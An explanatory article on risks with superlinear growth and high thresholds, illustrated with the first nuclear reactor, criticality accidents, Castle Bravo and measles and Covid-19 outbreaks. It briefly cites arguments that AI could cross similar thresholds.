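# Risks with superlinear growth and high thresholds, and how to govern technologies that carry them

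## What superlinear growth and high thresholds are

A risk grows superlinearly when its harm rises more than in proportion to its cause, or when the harm grows faster the larger it already is. It has a high threshold when little happens until the cause reaches a critical level far above anything people have experienced. Nuclear chain reactions, epidemics and the hole in the ozone layer are historical cases with one or both properties, and researchers now dispute whether artificial intelligence (AI) belongs with them. Mostly school-level mathematics explains why such a risk can look harmless for a long time and then leave little time to act.

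### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each time. A tap that puts ten litres into a bath this minute will put in ten more the next, so it is easy to work out when the bath will overflow.

A risk that depends on pairs of objects grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. If n objects move about in the same space, each could hit any of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible collisions when each pair is counted once. Ten objects make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of possible collisions. If every pair has the same chance of colliding in a given year, the expected number of collisions that year also roughly quadruples.

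A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its current size. This can be written as dN/dt = N/T, where N is the quantity, t is time and T is a constant, and it means that the doubling time stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow. Money at 1 percent compound interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, their essay on the first nuclear reactor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to using "exponential" to mean "fast".

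Hyperbolic growth is even steeper, because the growth rate rises with size: dN/dt = N²/C, where C is another constant. The solution is N = C/(t* − t), which reaches infinity at a finite time, t*. Each doubling takes half the time left before t*.

| Step | Linear (ten objects added per step) | Squared (possible collisions among those objects) | Exponential (doubles every step) | Hyperbolic (100 divided by the steps left until step 11) |
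|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 190 | 20 | 11 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,770 | 320 | 20 |
| 9 | 90 | 4,005 | 2,560 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,120 | 100 |
| 11 | 110 | 5,995 | 10,240 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column never exceeds the linear one up to step 10, so it looks like the mildest of the four until almost the end. At step 10.999 it reaches 100,000, while the exponential column is just over 10,200.

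The classic example of hyperbolic growth is world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They reasoned that humans, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head instead of being slowed by crowding. The curve matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent, and it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times the formula implied as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

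When the predicted date arrived, a little over 8 billion people were alive. A historian interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) said the formula had done fairly well until about 1993. After that it failed because people chose to have fewer children. For 2023 it gives roughly 50 billion people, about six times the real number. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with newer data and found that a hyperbola fits well from 1700 to 2000, after which the real figures diverge from it. Yakovenko tests for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero.

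So a hyperbolic curve implies that the rule behind it will break before the date when the curve reaches infinity. The curve doesn't show how the rule will break, and the break may be gentle. Three centuries of superlinear population growth ended with smaller families, not with the fatal crowding predicted in the 1960 paper.

### The multiplication factor

Many processes grow because each event causes more events of the same kind, as when a neutron splits an atom and frees more neutrons, or a sick person infects others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes. The process grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one.

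Suppose k is 0.9 and a single event occurs. On average, it causes 0.9 further events, which cause 0.81, which cause 0.729, and so on. The average total, including the first event, is S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … Multiplying the series by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). The average total is therefore 10 events when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99.

Reactor operators use the same formula. A US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook gives an example under *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (1993). An outside source feeds 100 neutrons per generation into a shut-down reactor with k at 0.6. One generation later there are 160 neutrons, the new 100 plus 60 produced by the previous batch. The count then rises to 196, then 218, and levels off at 250, which is 100 times 1/(1 − 0.6). In a second example, under *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical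 Multiplication*, k is 0.986, and the count levels off at about 71 times the source instead of 2.5 times. The chain reaction still doesn't run away, because k is below one. But 1/(1 − k) is a hyperbola, with k in place of time, and it climbs steeply just before the critical point. Anyone who keeps disturbing the system and measuring its response has a chance of seeing that climb.

When k is above one, the sum has no finite value, so it is more useful to look at the size of each generation. If a chain starts with one event and runs for 1,000 generations, the expected size of the last generation is about 0.00004 at k = 0.99, so the chain has almost certainly died out. At k = 1.01 it is about 21,000. Raising k by 0.02 therefore multiplies the expected size by nearly 500 million. This difference takes many generations to develop. After ten generations the expected sizes are 0.90 and 1.10, which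 an observer could hardly tell apart.

These figures are averages, which can be a poor guide to any single chain when k (which epidemiologists write as R) is above one. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses a model of new diseases in which an outbreak that starts from one case dies out by chance with probability 1/k, even when k is above one. At 1.01, 99 chains in every 100 die out. The average of 21,000 comes from the one that survives, which by then has about two million events per generation. Someone who watched a dozen of these chains would very likely see them all die out.

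The multiplication factor also doesn't measure speed. At k = 1.01, a chain takes about 70 generations to double, which is nearly a year if each generation lasts five days, but less than a tenth of a second if each lasts a thousandth of a second.

### Thresholds, high and otherwise

A threshold is a point in the world at which a small further change in a cause produces a large change in behaviour. For a chain, it lies at k = 1. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the individual events don't have to change at this point. In their example, adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the neutrons are the same on either side.

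Other models build the jump into the mechanism. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) sets the loss from an AI system at zero while some control parameter, such as computing power, stays below a critical value, and has the system jump to a harmful state above it. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extreme loss is then practically the chance of crossing the critical value. This is theory without data, and the conclusion holds only if the loss becomes enormous immediately past the critical value. In Perrier's worked example, the harmful state grows only as the square root of the distance past that value, so a very large loss would require going well beyond it.

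A high threshold lies far above the levels experienced so far, so the record below it looks safe. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an animal virus that needs several adaptations before it can spread among people. In one version, the early adaptations hardly help the virus spread. The multiplication factor goes from 0 to 0.1, stays at 0.1, then rises to 2. In a sample run, the virus jumped from animals to humans 6,173 times without taking hold before it finally took off. Only 0.16 percent of those outbreaks had gone beyond two cases.

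How much warning the record gives depends on the path the factor takes. When the same two researchers let it pass through 0.9 on its way to 2, the virus caused noticeably larger outbreaks that still died out, and a health agency could have spotted them. But it is hard to tell which path a real virus is on. After more than 400 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, the clusters in Indonesia were compatible with both paths. A clean record is still useful, because in the researchers' calculation 100 failed introductions are enough to show that the chance of take-off per introduction is very low. Further failures add little, and no number of them would show that it is zero.

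Several related ideas are easy to confuse with a threshold, including the tipping point, which official glossaries define differently. The *tipping point* entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, requires that the system fail to return to its initial state even if the pressure on it eases. The UN climate panel's definition, as reproduced on Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* page, is less strict and says that the system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The Global Tipping Points (2023) report emphasises change that sustains itself once past the threshold, and it allows for tipping that is not abrupt. A plain threshold requires none of these properties. For example, if k falls back below one, the chain reaction dies away, although this does not undo the burning that has already happened.

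An outside shock is also different from crossing a threshold. If a falling tree flattens a shed, a large cause has had a large effect, and the shed need not have been near any limit. A roof that has carried snow all winter crosses a threshold when one more centimetre makes it collapse.

A sudden advance in technology isn't necessarily a threshold either. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* distinguishes two events that writers on AI tend to confuse. The first was a leap from one invention to another. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times more potent. The second, which is the basis for the comparison with AI, is the change in a single pile of nuclear fuel from nearly inert to violently reactive as people add material to it.

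A trigger is a level set by a rule or policy at which someone must act. For example, a town might order an evacuation when the river gauge reads four metres. The council can change this trigger, but that doesn't change the real threshold, which is the height at which the river overflows its banks. A trigger may be below, at or above the real threshold. If it is above, the evacuation order comes after flooding has started.

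Growth and threshold are separate properties. A savings account has superlinear growth but no threshold, since there is no point at which the balance starts to grow in a different way. A light switch has only a threshold, because a gentle press does nothing and a slightly harder one turns on the lamp, which then stays at the same brightness. A chain reaction has both, since it grows only once it passes a threshold, and then grows exponentially.

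### Response lag

Response lag is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to when countermeasures take effect. Whether a lag is tolerable depends on how much time the growth leaves after that first sign, which under superlinear growth is usually less than people expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with bacteria in a dish that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible to the naked eye, then only hours more to cover the dish. Suppose someone first notices a speck at hour 30, when it covers a thousandth of the surface. Ten more doublings will cover the dish by hour 40. Three quarters of the available time passed before the colony was visible, and a disinfectant that needs twelve hours to work is already too late. Pianka, in *Exponential Population Growth*, notes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions,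 a pace that would bury the planet's surface a foot deep in a day and a half. Real bacteria run out of food before then, but a limit on growth helps little if that limit is the edge of the dish.

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett gives a classroom example of exponential growth. Bacteria that double every minute go into a bottle at 11:00 and fill it at noon. The bottle is 3 percent full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. Adding three empty bottles at noon would quadruple their space but give them only two more minutes of growth.

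If trouble becomes detectable when the growth has reached a fraction f of the level that does the damage, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/f). In Bartlett's example, where each doubling takes one minute, an f of 1/32 leaves five doublings, or five minutes. A response that takes ten minutes would have to start when the bottle was about a thousandth full. Because the relationship is logarithmic, better instruments add little time, as do extra bottles. A detector ten times as sensitive adds only 3.3 doublings. Slowing the growth helps more, because if each doubling takes two minutes instead of one, all the remaining time doubles.

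Delays in responding matter more under hyperbolic growth, because each doubling takes less time than the last while the response time may not shrink. Under the population formula published in 1960, a government that needed a year to respond would have lost about a thirtieth of a doubling time if it had started that year. If it had started at the end of 2025, its response would have come after the date when the formula gives an infinite population.

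This arithmetic is the starting point for an argument that risks combining superlinear growth with a high threshold deserve more attention than the harm they have done so far would suggest. According to this argument, having done little harm so far is weak evidence that a risk is safe, and the time between the first visible trouble and disaster may be shorter than the response lag. Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument for AI. They think AI will probably cross such thresholds, perhaps when AI systems can build better AI systems, and that nobody knows how far off the thresholds are. Their case doesn't rest entirely on thresholds, because they think superintelligent AI would be fatal whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They see the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act sooner.

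## The first nuclear reactor and later criticality accidents

Physicists understand nuclear chain reactions very well. On 2 December 1942, a team led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi was the first to deliberately take one past its threshold, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The team knew in advance almost exactly where the threshold lay. Later experimenters and factory workers had far better data but still crossed it by accident, and several died.

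### Finding the critical layer

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. Each uranium atom that splits usually frees two or three neutrons, and the graphite slows them so that they are more likely to split other atoms. Some neutrons leak out through the surface before they can do so. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so each new layer raised the multiplication factor, k, a little closer to one. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, estimated that k would have averaged about 1.054 in a pile of infinite size. The pile would therefore become critical once it was big enough to leak no more than about 5 percent of its neutrons.

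The builders could predict the critical size before reaching it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplied this steady source by 1/(1 − k), as a shut-down reactor does. The inverse of the neutron count therefore falls to zero at the critical point. Plotting it against the number of layers and extending a straight line through the points to zero shows how many layers the pile needs to become critical.

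Suppose the source alone would give 100 counts a minute, and each layer adds 0.05 to k.

| Layers | k | Counts per minute | 1 divided by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 333 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1.0 | no steady value | 0 |

The inverse of the neutron count falls from 0.005 at layer 10 to 0.004 at layer 12. These two readings are enough to predict that, at the same rate, it will reach zero at layer 20. At layer 12, the count itself has risen by only a quarter, and nothing about the pile looks dramatic.

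Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, explains a correction that the real pile needed. Even if the material had a k of exactly one at infinite size, the count at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius. Fermi's team therefore divided the squared radius by the count and plotted the result. The values in the last column of the table below come from extending a straight line through each reading and the one above it.

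| Layers | Counts per minute | Squared radius divided by count | Estimated critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. The early estimates were all too low, which was the safer direction for an error because anyone relying on them would have become careful sooner than necessary.

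The original design would have gone much further past the critical point. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height called for by the most cautious estimates, which were meant to ensure that it would work. The share of neutrons lost to leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so Fermi's figures imply that the complete sphere, with nothing in it to absorb neutrons, would have had a k of about 1.009. It would have behaved very differently from the pile the team ran because of the timing of the neutrons.

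### The run of 2 December 1942

The builders controlled the pile with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. They slid several strips into slots well before the critical layer and removed them once a day to take measurements. Any one strip was enough to keep k below one. On the evening of 1 December, the crews added the last layer. Their leaders, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, could tell from their measurements that the pile would go critical if they removed the cadmium. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the strips in place and waited until morning.

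The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) includes a narrative based on interviews with more than a dozen of the people present. One control rod was motor-driven. Another, called "Zip", hung on a weighted rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut it loose. Three men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. George Weil moved the last rod by hand.

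At 10:37 Weil pulled the rod out until 13 feet remained inside. The counters sped up, and the pen recording the neutron level climbed to a point Fermi had indicated on the graph, then levelled off, which showed that k was still below one. Weil withdrew the rod another foot and then another six inches, with the same result. At about 11:35 a safety rod slammed in automatically because someone had set its trip level too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

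In the afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot and then six inches, and the trace levelled off both times. Before the next withdrawal, of one more foot, Fermi told the physicist Arthur Compton that the trace would keep climbing, and it did. Fermi worked out the rate of rise on a slide rule every few minutes until it was clearly constant, then announced that the curve was exponential.

Accounts differ on how much the pile's output grew. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which would multiply it by about 16,000. Fermi gave a doubling time of roughly one minute with the last cadmium strip fully out. The 28 minutes comes from the Department of Energy's narrative, in which the run lasts from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote there moves the official start to 3:36, which leaves only 17 minutes. The sources agree that k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium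 removed and that the output reached a maximum of about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation reaching people in and around the building.

### Why the growth was slow

At k = 1.0006, output takes about 1,155 generations to double. In a graphite pile, most neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, output would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. Doubling took one or two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons arrive late.

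More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission are "prompt", meaning that they are released the instant the atom splits. The fragments release the other 0.65 percent or so an average of about 13 seconds later. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 × 13 seconds), some 85 times the figure for prompt neutrons alone. At k = 1.0006, this gives a doubling time of about 1.6 minutes.

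The chain reaction grows slowly only while it depends on delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone would give a factor of about 0.994, so the reaction would die out without the delayed ones. At a k of about 1.0065, called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. The output of a pile like Fermi's would then double roughly every second. At k = 1.01 it would double about five times a second, rising about a thousandfold in the second or two a man with an axe needs to react and swing.

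The pile had two thresholds less than 1 percent apart, at k = 1 and k = 1.0065. The operators had minutes to respond after it crossed the first, but would have had almost no time if it had crossed the second. The full-sized sphere in the original plan would have exceeded both.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a reactor which goes 0.65 percent further "explodes" is too strong as a general rule. Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of enriched uranium at Los Alamos, was deliberately taken slightly past prompt criticality more than a thousand times. The metal heated up and expanded, which let more neutrons escape and stopped the surge before anyone could have reacted. Such a surge can end without human help, but people nearby may already have received a fatal dose.

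### Small additions that crossed the line

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 accidents in plants that process nuclear material. One of the worst took place in September 1999 at the JCO company's site in Tokaimura, Japan, where three workers were dissolving enriched uranium in acid to make reactor fuel.

The limit for uranium of this enrichment was 2.4 kilograms per batch, and the order required seven batches, or 16.8 kilograms. The licence required the solution to go into tall, narrow columns, which leak too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. But the drain tap on the columns was only about ten centimetres above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers. The workers used a wide precipitation tank instead, pouring the solution in by hand through a funnel.

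Workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and two more the next morning. The tank then held six times the batch limit, but no chain reaction had started. Near the end of the seventh batch, at about 10:35, one began and set off the radiation alarms. It continued for nearly 20 hours, until teams drained the surrounding cooling water, which had been reflecting neutrons back into the tank, and then added boric acid to absorb more neutrons. The authorities evacuated residents within 350 metres. The man holding the funnel died 82 days after the accident, and the man pouring died after 210 days.

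The first six batches passed without incident, and the workers had no warning about the seventh because nobody was measuring neutrons. A neutron counter beside the tank could have supplied an inverse-count plot to warn them, but neutron detectors had to come from other nuclear sites after the accident. The company's licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event.

Louis Slotin had a fatal accident at Los Alamos in May 1946 even though he understood chain reactions as well as almost anyone alive. The U.S. Department of Energy lists him among those present at the Chicago experiment. He was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium sphere close to criticality by lowering a beryllium shell over it, which would reflect escaping neutrons back inside. One edge of the shell rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell slipped into place, and Slotin, one of eight people in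 the room, died nine days later. An accident with the same sphere nine months earlier had killed another experimenter. That man's counters had shown that one more brick of reflecting material would be too much, and he dropped the brick while pulling it away.

The inverse-count method also works only if people use it. At Los Alamos in April 1952, a team was stacking enriched uranium plates by remote control. Two people independently made the same kind of arithmetic error and concluded that eleven plates would be safe. The regulations required a graph of the readings, which would have clearly shown that eleven was too many, but nobody had drawn it. When the stack went critical, the operators were far enough away to be protected.

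Instruments can mislead even operators who are watching them. In October 1958, researchers at Vinča in Yugoslavia raised the level of heavy water in a reactor tank step by step. After the last step, the readings on two of their detectors rose and then levelled off. In Chicago, this had meant that the pile was still below its threshold, but the detectors at Vinča had reached the top of their range while the power kept rising. After several minutes, someone smelled ozone. Six people received very large doses of radiation, and one died.

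### The rules that followed

For about a decade after plants began handling significant amounts of nuclear material, there were no reported processing accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues think this was probably because operations were still small, which would have kept them far below the threshold. Production then grew quickly, and around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one accident a year.

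From the mid-1960s, accidents fell to around one every ten years. The reviewers credit staff who worked only on this hazard, published data on critical masses, written standards, and above all better-shaped vessels. A narrow cylinder or a thin slab leaks so many neutrons that it can stay below the threshold even when full of concentrated solution. Shape is a more dependable safeguard than a mass limit because nobody has to keep track of the mass, though it can fail. At a plant in Novosibirsk, slab-shaped tanks bulged over the years while a uranium crust built up inside them, and in 1997 they went critical.

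Engineers also limit k itself. A common rule requires the calculated k to stay at or below 0.95 even under bad conditions, such as flooding. This leaves a margin of at least 0.05 below criticality, nearly eight times the distance between criticality and prompt criticality. The margin has to cover errors in the nuclear data, the calculation and the description of the equipment.

Under the double contingency principle, designers arrange a process so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent failures at the same time. If each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in a million. If one cause can produce both, most of that protection disappears. Tokaimura had a batch limit and a safe vessel shape, but the workers bypassed both by deciding to collect every batch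 in the wide tank.

Even unrelated errors sometimes coincide. In January 1963 a supervisor at the Siberian Chemical Combine copied a uranium content of 180 grams per kilogram as 18. A laboratory check should have exposed the mistake, but the laboratory read out the result for a different vessel, whose contents happened to be ten times weaker, so the result matched the miscopied figure. More than 2,500 grams of uranium went into a vessel with a limit of 400 grams, and the solution went critical after workers moved it to a wider one. Four people received radiation doses, all far lower than those at Tokaimura.

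McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 accidents had more than one cause. The assurance that "two things would have to go wrong" is therefore weaker than it sounds, especially in a factory that runs for decades. Plants that follow the principle may still have avoided many accidents that a single error would otherwise have caused.

### Two calculations at the edge of knowledge

The physics behind all of these accidents was already known. Bomb designers in the 1940s and 1950s, by contrast, twice had to predict how nuclear reactions would behave under conditions in which nobody had tested them, and they got one prediction right and one badly wrong.

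The correct calculation addressed some physicists' worry that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the atmosphere fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, for the view that physicists knew before the first bomb test in July 1945 that this was impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report.

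The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to a hot region of air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate it away. Air is transparent, so most of that radiation escapes, and the burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they met, that every reaction released the highest plausible energy and, at first, that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could have produced in a large enough volume of air. This is loosely comparable to a k of about 0.6. They then added another effect that would drain more energy from a very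 large fireball, and concluded that there was no reason to expect the reaction to spread. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of five to six megatons and got 15. They knew that lithium-6, which made up about 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel, would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, was more or less inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up lithium-7 as well, producing extra tritium and releasing more neutrons.

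Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 residents received excessive doses. Brookings blames the miscalculated yield, but *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) argues that a bomb of the planned size would have contaminated the same islands. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that a seven-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud similar in height and width to Bravo's. One of them worked at the laboratory that designed the bomb and the other at a US defence agency, so both have a stake in the question, but the similar clouds are good evidence that the error in yield was not the whole cause.

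In the atmospheric calculation, the physicists replaced each unknown reaction rate with the worst value they could justify, so any error would most likely overstate the danger. Bravo's designers in effect set lithium-7's unknown contribution to zero. A worst-case calculation protects only against processes someone has thought to include, but it would have covered lithium-7, because the designers knew it was in the bomb.

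People can also know where a threshold lies without knowing how violent things will be beyond it. In July 1954 engineers in Idaho pushed a small reactor called BORAX-I far past prompt criticality as a final experiment before dismantling it. They expected the test to release 80 megajoules and melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates. It released 135 megajoules and caused a steam explosion that threw a one-tonne mechanism about nine metres into the air.

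### Understanding and procedure

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Fermi's experiment to argue that real safety comes from knowing how a system works. The pile stood in a major city with no containment building, and high-school dropouts waiting for their military call-up did much of the stacking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disaster was avoided "by understanding, not by safety theater", because Fermi knew what the pile would do. They concede that he might have been wrong, and that an unknown effect like the one that surprised the Bravo designers could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. They tell the story because they think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile. Whether AI has anything like the inverse-count method is an open question.

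Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fits the pile fairly well, but the team couldn't locate the threshold through understanding alone. Fermi concluded afterwards that they had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004 in their earlier small-scale experiments. That error is at least five times the margin by which the finished pile passed the threshold, and about half the distance from the threshold to prompt criticality. Fermi knew from theory what to count, but he needed the nightly counts to work out where to stop. The team also took more precautions than the story suggests, including daily checks with the cadmium out, automatic safety rods, and separate groups who rehearsed their parts. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that these measures worked because the people who designed them understood the pile.

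The Tokaimura accident supports them. The paperwork existed, including a licence in which the accident was declared not credible, but McLaughlin and colleagues list weak understanding at all levels of the company among the likely causes. They also found that none of the 22 processing accidents involved new physics or a faulty calculation by a safety analyst. In each case, someone knew enough to prevent the accident, but that knowledge hadn't reached the person handling the material.

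Slotin understood the physics, but he lacked a rule against holding up the shell with a screwdriver, or a device that would have made this unnecessary. The Los Alamos team of 1952 knew how to draw the graph but didn't do it. A good procedure protects experts when they are tired, hurrying or showing off. It also protects workers who will never study the physics, as long as it was written by someone who has. After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos moved such experiments to remote control. Nearly all processing vessels in the Soviet Union once had unsafe shapes, but plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them by 1968.

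## Epidemics and the cost of acting a week late

An epidemic is a chain reaction among people. Epidemiologists call its multiplication factor the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects. Fermi's team could count neutrons as the pile grew, but health officials usually learn of an infection days or weeks after it happens, and by then the infected person has often passed it on.

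### The immunity threshold

R depends on the population as well as the germ. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the value of R when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, a case can infect only the remaining 1 − p, so R = R₀(1 − p). R equals one at the immunity threshold, p = 1 − 1/R₀. Above this threshold, outbreaks die out even though some people could still catch the disease.

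Estimates of R₀ for measles usually run from about 12 to 18. At 15, the herd immunity threshold is 93.3 percent. With 94 percent of people immune, each case causes 0.9 more on average, and an outbreak that starts with one case averages ten cases. With 92 percent immune, each case causes 1.2 more on average and the outbreak can keep growing, but in the model Arinaminpathy and McLean used for new diseases, five out of six single introductions would still die out by chance. A town just below the threshold could therefore import measles several times without a large outbreak, and people there could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

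The threshold is also uncertain, at 91.7 percent if R₀ is 12 and 94.4 percent if it is 18. The director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, said that stopping measles takes two vaccine doses for at least 95 percent of people in every community (PAHO, 2025). That target exceeds the threshold by less than these figures suggest, because the vaccine fails to protect a few of the people who get it.

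The words "every community" matter because a high average can hide a group with low immunity. Suppose a province has 100,000 people, of whom 95,000 live in towns where 97 percent are immune and 5,000 belong to a close-knit community where only 77 percent are. Across the province, 96 percent are immune, which is above the threshold. But if the two groups never mix, R is 0.45 in the towns and 3.45 in the community, so one case in the community could lead to hundreds.

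### Measles in the Americas, 2025 and 2026

Measles has recently spread through such gaps on a large scale. PAHO (2026) confirmed 14,891 cases and 29 deaths in the Americas in 2025, and 22 of the dead were indigenous people. In an August 2026 risk assessment, PAHO (2026) reported 45,262 cases in the first 28 weeks of the year, about six times as many as in the same weeks of 2025.

| | Confirmed cases, 2025 | Confirmed cases, first 28 weeks of 2026 |
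|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5,436 | 1,102 |
| Guatemala | 1 | 28,543 |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 12,120 |
| United States | 2,242 | 2,260 |
| All of the Americas | 14,891 | 45,262 |

Guatemala had a single measles case in 2025, which gave almost no warning of the outbreak that followed. By 13 November 2026, the region had recorded 58,213 cases and 82 deaths for the year (7 News Belize, *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge*, 2026). The US count had risen to 5,412, the highest since 1991, and more than 590 people had been hospitalized over the year (Inquisitr, *PAHO panel finds US lost measles elimination status, KFF Health News reports*, 2026).

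Regional vaccination coverage was well short of the target. EMPHNET's *Ten countries in the Americas report measles outbreaks in 2025* puts it at 89 percent for the first dose and 79 percent for the second in 2024. Of those who caught measles, 71 percent were unvaccinated and another 18 percent had unknown vaccination status. Canada's outbreak lasted more than a year, mainly in under-vaccinated communities, according to Health Policy Watch's *Canada loses measles elimination status*. A researcher quoted in CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025) blamed a shortage of family doctors and cuts to public health funding and to outreach in religious and rural communities.

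A country loses its measles elimination status when the same strain has circulated there without a break for 12 months. Canada lost its status on 10 November 2025, and PAHO (2025) announced that the Americas as a whole had lost theirs too. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States lost their status on 17 November 2026. The United States had been free of endemic measles since 2000. Canada has meanwhile stopped the chain of transmission that led to the loss of its status.

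The 12-month rule is a good test of whether R has reached one. Measles takes roughly two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a year is about 26 generations. At R = 0.9, fewer than one chain in a hundred would last that long in the simple model above. But the rule is too slow to serve as an alarm. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the start of the US outbreaks to 20 January 2025, so the verdict came 22 months later. Part of the delay came from tracing cases. Officials declared the first big outbreak, in West Texas, over in August 2025, and Disease Daily's *Canada and the Region of the Americas Lose Measles Elimination Status* explains that PAHO then had to establish whether later cases in states such as Utah and South Carolina belonged to the same chain.

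### Spring 2020

Covid-19 spread less readily than measles, but in early 2020 almost nobody was immune to it. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated R₀ in England at 2.8, which gives an immunity threshold of about 64 percent. By December 2020 only about 8 to 22 percent of people had caught the virus, depending on the English region, so bringing R below one depended mostly on people having fewer contacts. Even this limited immunity mattered when R was close to one. During the second lockdown, in November 2020, R was 0.88, and Knock and colleagues calculate that it would have been 1.05 without immunity from the first wave.

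*Mapping social distancing measures to the reproduction number for COVID-19* finds that daily deaths in the UK grew at a rate of 0.23 per day between 13 and 30 March, which means they doubled every three days. At that rate, daily deaths increase about fivefold in a week (e^(0.23 × 7) ≈ 5).

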